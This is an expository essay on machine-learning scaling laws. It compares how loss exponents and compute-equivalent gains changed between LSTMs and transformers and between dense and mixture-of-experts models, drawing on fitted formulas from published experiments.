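# Which Regularities of Deep Learning Survived Its Changes of Method

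## The three changes of method and what it means for a regularity to survive

Deep learning trains neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on large amounts of data. These networks perform better with more size, data and computing power, and the improvement is smooth enough for simple formulas to describe. Companies use the formulas to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate what later AI systems will be able to do. Both assume that a formula fitted to existing systems will also hold for systems nobody has built yet. But the field has changed its methods three times since 2017, and a formula from before a change may not describe the systems that come after it.

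### How a language model learns

Most of the measurements concern language models. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random, and so do its predictions. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Researchers call this first stage, learning from ordinary text, pretraining.

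The standard measure of success is the loss, the model's average prediction error on text outside its training data. It is computed by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, then averaging. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^-2, or about 14%. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

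Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate it. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out the correction to that parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

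### Power laws and the two-term formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in each of these quantities, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. When compute C was allocated optimally, the loss was proportional to C^-0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

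On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. The exponent (here 0.05) sets the slope, and the prefactor, the number that multiplies the whole expression, sets the height. The prefactor is less fundamental than the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues remark that their prefactors have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens.

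A pure power law falls towards zero, which a loss cannot do. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who also corrected the earlier advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B are prefactors, and a and b are exponents. The formula is called "two-term" because two of its terms shrink with scale.

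Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a published chart and refitted the Chinchilla formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, where the original fit had E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Rounding explained part of the gap, and the rest came from an optimiser that had stopped too early. At Chinchilla's compute, the refit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the original values implied about 70.

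The refitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, and 0.08 comes from each of the two terms that shrink as model size and training data grow. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, took about the same compute to train. Its predicted loss is 2.00, with 0.05 from the size term and 0.13 from the data term.

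Scaling exponents can be compared across methods only when the laws have the same functional form, meaning the shape of the law apart from its numbers. The refitted exponents imply that the reducible part of the loss falls roughly as C^-0.18, so that ten times the compute leaves about 66% of it. The 0.18 here and the 0.05 of Kaplan and colleagues describe different quantities, so the gap between them is not evidence that anything changed in how networks learn. Fitted values are also uncertain. The refit moved the exponent b from 0.28 to 0.37 with no new method and no new data, and the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value. A difference of that size between an old architecture and a new one is therefore weak evidence of a real change unless the same people fitted both curves in the same way.

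### What changed, and when

Until 2017 the standard network for text was the recurrent network, usually an LSTM. It reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step from its previous state. Step 500 therefore has to wait for step 499, which leaves hardware that could do thousands of operations at once partly idle. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* proposed the transformer, which drops the running memory. For each token, the network instead computes a weight for every earlier token in the context and draws on each in proportion. (In the original version, designed for translation, tokens in the source sentence could also draw on later ones.) A transformer can process all positions of a training text in parallel, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. The larger of the paper's two models set a record in English-to-German translation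 with about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what the best earlier combination of recurrent models had needed. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), transformers had begun to appear in the majority of leading language systems by 2018.

The move from dense to sparse models took much longer. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate that scores them for each token, keeps the few with the highest scores and blends their outputs. The idea dates from 1991, but in its early form every expert usually ran on every input, so it saved no computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it sparse at large scale, with up to 137 billion parameters. In one comparison, they held the computation per token roughly constant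 and raised the number of experts to 4,096, with four active at a time. The loss was about 0.27 lower than that of dense models using the same amount of computation. They published in January 2017, five months before the transformer, and placed their experts between LSTM layers, so the move to sparse models overlapped with the move to transformers from the start.

Sparse transformers followed. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces their development from GShard, a translation model with more than 600 billion parameters, through the openly available Mixtral to Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them per token. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, an activation ratio of about 2%. By the mid-2020s, sparse designs were ordinary in frontier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025)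 describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the design the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from its running cost.

The most recent change is in how developers divide compute, most of which had gone to pretraining. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. It also reasons at length before it answers, which uses inference-time compute, the compute a trained model uses while answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports steady gains from more reinforcement learning and from more inference-time compute. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, the older GPT-4o solved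 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

Transformers replaced recurrent networks, and sparse models replaced dense ones, but developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning to pretraining rather than replacing it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines all three changes. It is a transformer with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token. Its developers pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens of text and then applied reinforcement learning. They also trained it to reason at several levels of effort.

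### Four degrees of survival

A law can survive such a change to one of four degrees, so asking only whether it "still holds" is too coarse. Each degree leaves a forecaster with something different. A degree describes one law under one change, so the same switch of architecture may leave one formula intact and invalidate another.

In the best case, the exponent and prefactor both stay the same, so forecasts made before the change still hold without new measurements. Kaplan and colleagues saw something close to this for a mild change, the shape of a transformer. At a fixed number of parameters, a network of 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is a lot to hope for after a large change, since even a new way of splitting text into tokens is enough to change the prefactor.

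More often, the hope is only that the exponent will carry over, even if the prefactor changes. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Within a domain, better architectures lowered the error but did not change the exponent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar, but the optimal diffusion model for a given compute budget used 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the Chinchilla rule prescribes and was correspondingly smaller.

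Here a forecast's slope still holds, and a few careful runs with the new method can correct its starting point. The new method needs less compute to match the old one's performance, by a constant factor called the compute-equivalent gain. Because exponents are small, modest shifts in loss correspond to large gains. With an exponent of 0.05, a loss 10% lower is worth about eight times the compute. An old forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss is then too high by this gain at every scale.

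If only the functional form carries over, the error does grow with scale. For example, if the old and new methods start level and the exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the new method has no advantage at the start, but its advantage is equivalent to 4 times as much compute after a thousandfold increase in compute and 16 times as much after a millionfold increase. No single compute-equivalent gain describes this difference, and a test at one scale cannot reveal it. The old forecast still predicts the kind of curve, but someone has to train a new series of models across several scales to estimate its parameters.

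Researchers disagree about how often exponents change. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general mechanisms fix them, including the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. They derive a reducible loss that falls as C^(-1/6), close to the 0.18 that the refitted Chinchilla numbers imply, and expect architecture and data to affect only the prefactors. They offer this as a hypothesis and test it only on transformer families, so the agreement is weak evidence about a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) collects cases in which architecture did change the rate of improvement. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, building in the right physical symmetries altered the exponents. On artificial languages with a strict hierarchy, convolutional networks, whose structure matched that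 hierarchy, improved faster with scale than transformers. These cases are counterexamples to the claim that exponents never change, but they come from physics and synthetic text and leave open what happens in ordinary language.

Sometimes the law needs a new variable or a new form. For example, o1's accuracy on the AIME rose from 74% to 93% while the parameters (N), training data (D) and training compute (C) stayed the same, so no formula in N, D and C can describe the rise. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, which rules out a power law that rises without limit and suggests an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid).

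Sparse models raise a related difficulty because N can mean either the active parameters or all of them. For the large DeepSeek-V4 model, 6ND comes to about 10^25 FLOP with active parameters and about 3 × 10^26 with all of them. Only the smaller figure approximates the compute, but the idle experts still store knowledge that lowers the loss. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes one functional form that covers parameters, data, training steps, inference steps and other settings together. An older forecast may still be right about the kind of model it assumed, a dense one that answers without long reasoning, but be of little help in predicting the systems people actually use.

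### What the evidence can show

Controlled training runs give the best evidence about causes. Researchers train two kinds of model on the same data at several scales and compare the fitted curves. If the exponents differ, the method is the likely reason. Hardly anyone can afford hundreds of runs near the frontier, so the results usually have to be extrapolated, which is risky even within a single method. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the two-term formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the target model and the models used to fit the formula.

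The record of released models covers the largest systems, including those whose developers publish no experiments. It can show that a trend changed or continued, as when the research group Epoch AI found that its index of frontier capability rose faster after the first reasoning models. It is much worse at showing why, because developers change architecture, data and later training all at once from one release to the next. Li therefore warns against treating differences between published scores as the effect of a design.

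Forecasts written in advance have one advantage over both because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. Hoffmann and colleagues made a small one when they predicted, from runs that used much less compute, that Gopher's compute would be better used to train a model a quarter of the size on about four times the data. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. But that forecast stayed within one method, and the researchers controlled the compute. Forecasts that span a change of method usually also depend on a guess about how fast compute will grow, so an accurate one may be right because two errors cancelled out.

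## Training experiments that compare recurrent networks with transformers

Small recurrent networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train them alongside transformers and compare the scaling curves directly. The few groups that have done so agree that both kinds of network follow power laws, but disagree about whether the switch to transformers changed the exponent. This is partly because some groups varied the amount of data and others varied the amount of compute.

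### Measurements from before transformers took over

Hestness and colleagues published their measurements in December 2017, half a year after the transformer appeared. All their networks were recurrent or convolutional. Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, apply the same small filters at every position of the input. The researchers shuffled each training set and cut it into shards, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each shard, they looked for the model size with the lowest error on a fixed validation set. In most cases they also tuned the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The final curve joins the best model for each amount of data, so it does not flatten just because one network is too small to use more data. The experiments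 took about 50 years of GPU time.

Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four domains, but at very different rates:

| Task | Exponent | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, word by word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Language modelling, character by character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
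| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, at which halving the error would take four times or twice the data. The exponent also varied with the scoring. For the same image networks, it was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when a correct answer anywhere in the top five counted. A fair comparison of two architectures therefore has to use the same task and the same measure of error.

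Within one task, changing the architecture or the training algorithm barely changed the exponent. On word-level language modelling, LSTMs with two layers, LSTMs with four layers and recurrent highway networks, which do several layers of computation at each time step, all had exponents within about 1% of 0.0656. Two speech recognisers with quite different designs both had an exponent of 0.299. For character models, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a more elaborate training algorithm, lowered the error by about 5%, but the exponents were almost the same (0.094 and 0.095).

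Hestness and colleagues concluded from this that researchers can compare architectures on small data sets, because the better one should keep its proportional lead on large ones. That holds only if the architectures have the same scaling exponent, and their experiments did not include the transformer, which soon replaced all the architectures they had used for language modeling.

### What an LSTM loses in a long context

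In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers that had the same number of parameters. They trained both on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

The LSTM's fixed-size memory explains this. It has little to store early in the context, but it has to discard more as the text gets longer. The average loss over 1,024 tokens combines positions where the transformer has no advantage with positions where it has a clear one, so the measured gap depends on the length of the text.

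Given this result, the gap might also grow with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of a token's position in the context, with a greater power for larger models, so larger models gain more from more context. If LSTMs cannot gain in the same way, they should fall further behind as networks grow. But we cannot tell from a comparison at equal parameters how much compute the transformer saves. The same experiments included transformers that apply one set of parameters repeatedly, which did slightly better than ordinary transformers of the same size but used more computation for each parameter.

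### Comparisons at equal compute

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared the two architectures by compute, on speech rather than text. Their data were 23,000 hours of voice commands and questions recorded in people's homes. The networks learned to predict about a tenth of a second of sound at a time, without transcripts. For each architecture, they first found the best ratio of width to depth, then trained networks of several sizes and fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute.

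An irreducible loss of 0.306 fitted both architectures, which suggests that it depends on the data rather than the network. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers, so halving the reducible part of the loss took about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and about 34 times with a transformer. The LSTMs did better at small sizes but worse at large ones, so a researcher who tested only small networks would have chosen the worse architecture for large ones.

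The most detailed experiments on text are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They compared three families of networks trained on the same web text: LSTMs of the kind used before 2017, "retro" transformers close to the original design, and modern transformers. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million. All trained on 128-token sequences, with 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would stop before reaching the best loss for its compute.

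They tuned the learning rate separately for each family. At each of 11 network widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs and estimated the best one, then fitted a formula to set the rate for all other sizes. They also improved on the historical LSTM recipe by removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small data set. With so much web text, dropout only did harm, and removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They used a single LSTM layer because two layers did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent.

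Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from every measurement before fitting. Without this step, the slope is misleading because the curve flattens on a logarithmic plot as it nears the irreducible loss, even if the reducible part keeps falling at the same rate. When they estimated the irreducible loss from the data instead, it was close to 1.9 for all three families, and assuming any value from 1.6 to 2.2 had little effect on the exponents. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones.

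The modern transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM almost quadrupled within one set of experiments. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a total loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor) and 29 times less to reach 4.4 (2.5 above the floor).

The retro transformer lacks four changes made after 2017: a newer activation function, a different kind and placement of normalisation, rotary position encoding (a newer way of representing each token's position), and a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. Together these changes gave an improvement of only a factor of 1.33 at a loss of 5.3, and the exponent is nearly the same with and without them. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent also left the exponent roughly unchanged, as it had for the recurrent networks of Hestness and colleagues. So most changes behaved as that earlier work had led people to expect,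 and the move from LSTM to transformer was the exception.

The experiments also suggest that measuring improvements separately can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues undid the four changes one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the gain from all four together was 1.33. They compare this to putting an old engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than in the car it was built for.

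### Why unequal exponents make the gain grow

The growth of the gain follows from the two power laws. Suppose that both methods have the same irreducible loss E, that the old one has compute exponent a and prefactor K, and that the new one has exponent b and prefactor M. With compute C, the old method reaches the loss

L = E + K C^-a

Let C' be the compute with which the new method reaches the same loss:

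L = E + M C'^-b

The two right-hand sides are equal, so the floor cancels and C' = (M/K)^(1/b) × C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the old method's compute divided by the new method's:

f(C) = C/C' = (K/M)^(1/b) × C^(1 - a/b)

The first factor is a constant. If a equals b, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain grows as C^(1 - a/b). Because the gain depends on the ratio of the exponents, a small difference between them can have a large effect when both are small.

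With a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, the power is 1 - 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute then multiplies the transformer's gain by 10^0.28, or 1.9, and each thousandfold increase multiplies it by 6.9. The fitted prefactors, 39.7 for the LSTM and 86.2 for the modern transformer, fix the level:

| LSTM's training compute | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
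|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 7 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 49 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 340 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. If the curves are extended to less compute, they cross near 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be better, much as Droppo and Elibol saw in speech. Their speech exponents imply slower growth, with a 1.4-fold increase for each tenfold increase in compute.

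As a function of the new method's compute C' rather than the old method's, the gain grows with a larger exponent, b/a - 1.

The derivation also requires both methods to level off at the same loss. If the old method levelled off at a higher loss, no amount of compute would bring it below that point, and the gain there would have no finite value. The two studies that fitted this limit for both architectures found no such difference. Unequal exponents also mean that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs partly reflects how fast compute has grown.

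### How far the LSTM curve can be trusted

All of this depends on an LSTM exponent measured on very small networks. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run of Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^17 FLOP, a few million times less than Chinchilla. Even the gain of 29 probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches the corresponding loss only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but it covers only the scatter of points around the line. It doesn't account for the possibility that every LSTM in the series was badly tuned, and increasingly so at larger sizes, which would make the curve too shallow. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened. They tuned the learning rate but kept the batch size at 128 for the LSTMs, and they backpropagated gradients through only 32 tokens at a time. Researchers took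 years to learn how to scale transformers well, which included correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute, and nobody has put comparable work into LSTMs.

The transformer exponent, 0.093, is easier to check than the LSTM exponent. It falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024 with the same tokeniser and slightly different data. There are hardly any other LSTM results to compare with, and results from separate studies would not help much anyway. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit implies a compute exponent of 0.154 for transformers, so two transformer studies with different data and tokenisers differ by more than twice as much as the LSTM and transformer do here. All the evidence for a change of exponent comes from experiments in which one group trained both architectures.

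The 128-token sequences, however, probably favored the recurrent networks. Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs to be weak in long contexts, so the transformer's lead might well have been larger with 1,024 tokens.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated efficiency gain at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues combined their results with estimates for other innovations and estimated that training efficiency had improved 3,360-fold over LSTMs by 2023. They then varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, a change of less than 0.007, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their 2026 abstract at the machine-learning conference ICML gave 6,930-fold, about twice the later figure. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size at the compute budgets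 that matter today.

### Growing the data or growing the compute

The main evidence on the other side comes from translation. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of network on up to 512 million English-German sentence pairs. These were a standard transformer, a transformer of the kind used for language models, and a hybrid in which a transformer reads the source sentence and an LSTM writes the translation. Each had about 300 million parameters, far more than the LSTMs of Gundlach and colleagues. A single data exponent, 0.285, fitted all three. The fitted prefactors imply that, while data were the bottleneck, the hybrid needed only about 8% more data than the standard transformer to reach any given loss.

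This is weaker evidence for an unchanged exponent than it looks. The hybrid still uses a transformer to process the source sentence. The texts are also short, at about 54 tokens for a sentence and its translation together, and LSTMs do well on short texts. Bansal and colleagues fitted one exponent to all three networks. The close fit shows that a common exponent is possible, but not how much the separate exponents could differ. They leave open whether the result extends to very different architectures.

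Even without these doubts, the translation result would not contradict the others, because it concerns a different exponent. If developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the compute exponent in the two-term formula is the product of the size and data exponents divided by their sum (0.18 for the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37). An architecture with the same data exponent but a size exponent of only 0.25 would have a compute exponent of 0.15. An experiment that only added data would find the same exponent for both architectures.

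Hestness and colleagues had already recorded a mild case of this. Their two-layer and four-layer LSTMs had the same data exponent, but the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data for two layers and the 0.78 power for four. If training makes a fixed number of passes over the data, compute C grows as model size times data, and the loss falls as C^-0.039 for two layers and C^-0.037 for four. The deeper LSTMs therefore fall slowly further behind as compute increases.

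Most likely, then, the data exponent changed little, if at all, while the compute exponent rose. The functional form stayed the same in either case. A forecaster in 2017 with a good LSTM curve would have correctly predicted a power law with a floor, and even the level of the floor, but would have underestimated how much each further increase in compute would improve performance.

Another possible explanation, besides general mechanisms of the kind Liu and Gore propose, is that the data fix the exponent. Bansal and colleagues discuss the conjecture that the data exponent reflects the number of dimensions along which the data vary, as the network represents them. This fits their finding that the exponent fell from about 0.27 to 0.20 when a translation program, instead of human translators, produced the source sentences. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*,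 Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) explain why convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on hierarchical artificial languages, even when both learn from the same data. In the languages they study, each hidden symbol expands by one of m rules into further symbols, level by level, down to the tokens. To work out l levels of this hierarchy, a transformer needs an amount of data that grows as m^(2l), while a convolutional network needs an amount that grows only as m^l. The convolutional network applies the same parameters at every position, so it can use a rule it learns in one place everywhere else. Each level reduces the remaining loss by the same factor, which makes the convolutional network's exponent twice the transformer's. Experiments with four-level languages matched the prediction, and the advantage at the deeper levels disappeared when the researchers stopped the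 network from sharing parameters across positions. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) takes an intermediate position, deriving one set of laws that holds across architectures, with exponents that depend on details such as the training algorithm.

### Other architectures and modern recurrent networks

If the exponent can change with the architecture, designs other than the transformer should have distinctive exponents too. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of about ten designs, none of them an LSTM, on the same text and for the same number of steps. The models ranged from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each design's performance against compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. Variants that kept most of its structure came close,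 such as one with gated activation functions at 0.49. Designs that replaced or approximated attention had much shallower slopes, with 0.32 for a convolutional network and 0.25 for the Performer, which approximates attention so that computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Between the second-largest and largest of the Performer's four sizes, its loss fell by 2.7%, while the standard transformer's fell by 8.4% over the same step.

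Tay and colleagues fitted these slopes without subtracting an irreducible loss, and they trained every model for the same number of steps, which does not give each its best use of compute, so the slopes are not comparable with the exponents from the other studies. Their order still shows that small changes to the transformer left its scaling roughly intact while large ones did not, as Gundlach and colleagues also found with their retro transformer and LSTMs. Tay and colleagues also found that the best design changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, which was produced by an automated search, performed about as well as the standard transformer at the smallest sizes but fell behind at larger ones.

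Newer recurrent networks suggest that recurrence itself does not scale badly. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can process all positions of a training text in parallel, as a transformer does, and its compute grows only in proportion to the text's length. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers of the Llama 2 type in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, several hundred thousand times as much compute as the largest LSTM runs of Gundlach and colleagues. At equal compute, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformers over the whole range.

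With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponents were almost the same, at 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. The transformer's was also slightly higher at four other ratios. Taken at face value, this difference would let the transformer catch up very slowly, gaining about 15% in relative efficiency for each tenfold increase in compute. But Beck and colleagues did not subtract the irreducible loss in these fits. The xLSTM's loss is lower and therefore closer to that floor, where a curve looks flatter, so its fitted exponent would be slightly smaller even if the exponents for the reducible loss were equal. A more serious concern is that both architectures used a training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have lowered the xLSTM's loss relative to the transformer's even if it did not affect the exponents.

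The xLSTM's lead fairly clearly comes from spending less computation on relating tokens to one another, which allows a larger network for the same compute budget. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each budget, the xLSTM and the transformer reached about the same loss at the same size. The saving grows with text length. From 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget became smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

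## Training experiments that compare dense with sparse models

Sparse models keep the transformer's attention layers and change only the feed-forward layers between them, which is a smaller change than replacing recurrence with attention. Even so, the first large study of sparse models predicted that their advantage over dense models would vanish at very large sizes, and the next study found that it would grow. Later experiments explain most of this disagreement. They suggest that sparsity reduces the compute needed for a given loss by a factor that grows only slowly with scale. Researchers had to refit nearly every formula to reach this result.

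### How a sparse layer routes a token

Each block of a dense transformer has an attention layer, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token on its own. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces all or some of them with E experts and a router, the gate that chooses among them. The token reaches the router as a vector x, a list of numbers. The router multiplies x by a small matrix to get one score per expert and turns the K highest scores into weights for the outputs of those experts:

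y = g_1 f_1(x) + ... + g_K f_K(x)

Here f_i(x) is the output of a chosen expert and g_i is its weight. Choosing an expert is a yes-or-no decision, which gradient descent cannot adjust directly. But because the weights multiply the outputs, changing a score slightly changes the loss slightly, so training can improve the router along with the experts. Routers can overload a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use or a correction that raises the scores of underused experts.

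A dense scaling law uses a single parameter count, N, but a sparse model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 experts per block, one of them active for each token. It has 5.0 billion parameters but uses only 321 million, or 6.4%, for each token. That share is about twice the fraction of experts used (1/32), because every token also uses the attention layers and the vocabulary tables.

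### A prediction that the advantage would fade

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, kept the active parameters as N and added the number of experts as a second variable. They trained 168 models at DeepMind, with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts in every second feed-forward layer. They compared three ways of routing: learned scores with a step that evens out the load, reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule based on the token's number in the vocabulary. One formula described all three:

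log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Without the third term, this would be a power law in N multiplied by a power law in E, and doubling the experts would lower the loss by the same percentage in every model. The measurements contradicted that. With the best routing method, doubling the experts lowered the loss by about 2.4% at 15 million active parameters but only 1.3% at 1.3 billion. The positive coefficient c describes this decline. (The full version also replaces E with a quantity that levels off, because returns diminish beyond a few hundred experts.)

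The slope for experts is b + c log N, so the benefit of adding experts should end when log N = -b/c. For the best method, b was -0.108 and c was 0.009, which puts the limit at around 10^12 active parameters. Using unrounded values, Clark and colleagues got 937 billion for this method and 85 and 83 billion for the other two. These limits are very uncertain. For routing by reinforcement learning, a change of 0.01 in b would have moved the limit to 9 billion. Such a low limit is unlikely, because a separate model with about 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts still clearly beat its dense equivalent.

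They also rewrote the law in terms of compute per token and total parameters. In this form, nearly the same curve fitted models that used one, two or four experts per token, whereas the version in N and E needed new coefficients for each number of experts used. So a law for sparse models needs two measures of size, and which two are chosen affects how well the law applies to a new design.

### Why a later study found the opposite

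Clark and colleagues trained models of every size on 130 billion tokens in their main runs. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, which earlier models had usually made as large as the feed-forward layer they replaced. They defined granularity, G, as the width of the feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. With G = 8, each of 64 full-size experts becomes eight small ones, and the router sends each token to 8 of the 512. The number of active parameters stays the same, but the router has many more combinations of experts to choose from.

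From more than 100 runs, they fitted one law for sparse models and one for dense models:

Sparse: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

N is the total number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables. By these formulas, a sparse model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and the factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. The largest sparse runs used less than 10^20 FLOP, so the factor of 40 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

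Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier study's result to its fixed training length. A model with a trillion active parameters would get only 0.13 tokens per parameter from 130 billion tokens, far too few to make use of its size, let alone of extra experts. Clark and colleagues had already found signs of this in the earlier study. When they trained their smallest models on four times as many tokens, loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for the model with 512 experts. They expected the limit on useful model size to rise with more tokens.

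The formulas of Krajewski and colleagues do not fully bear out their explanation, however. They give sparse models the smaller data term at any realistic training length, and at 130 billion tokens they do not reproduce the predicted crossover. The later law of Ludziejewski and colleagues shows the effect of training length better, because it lets the number of experts change every part of the two-term formula:

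L = L0 + m(E)/N^μ(E) + n(E)/D^ν(E)

L0 is the irreducible loss, and N is now the number of active parameters. The prefactors m and n are powers of the number of experts, and the exponents μ and ν change linearly with the logarithm of that number. The fit uses more than 280 models with 1 to 32 full-size experts and up to 2.7 billion active parameters.

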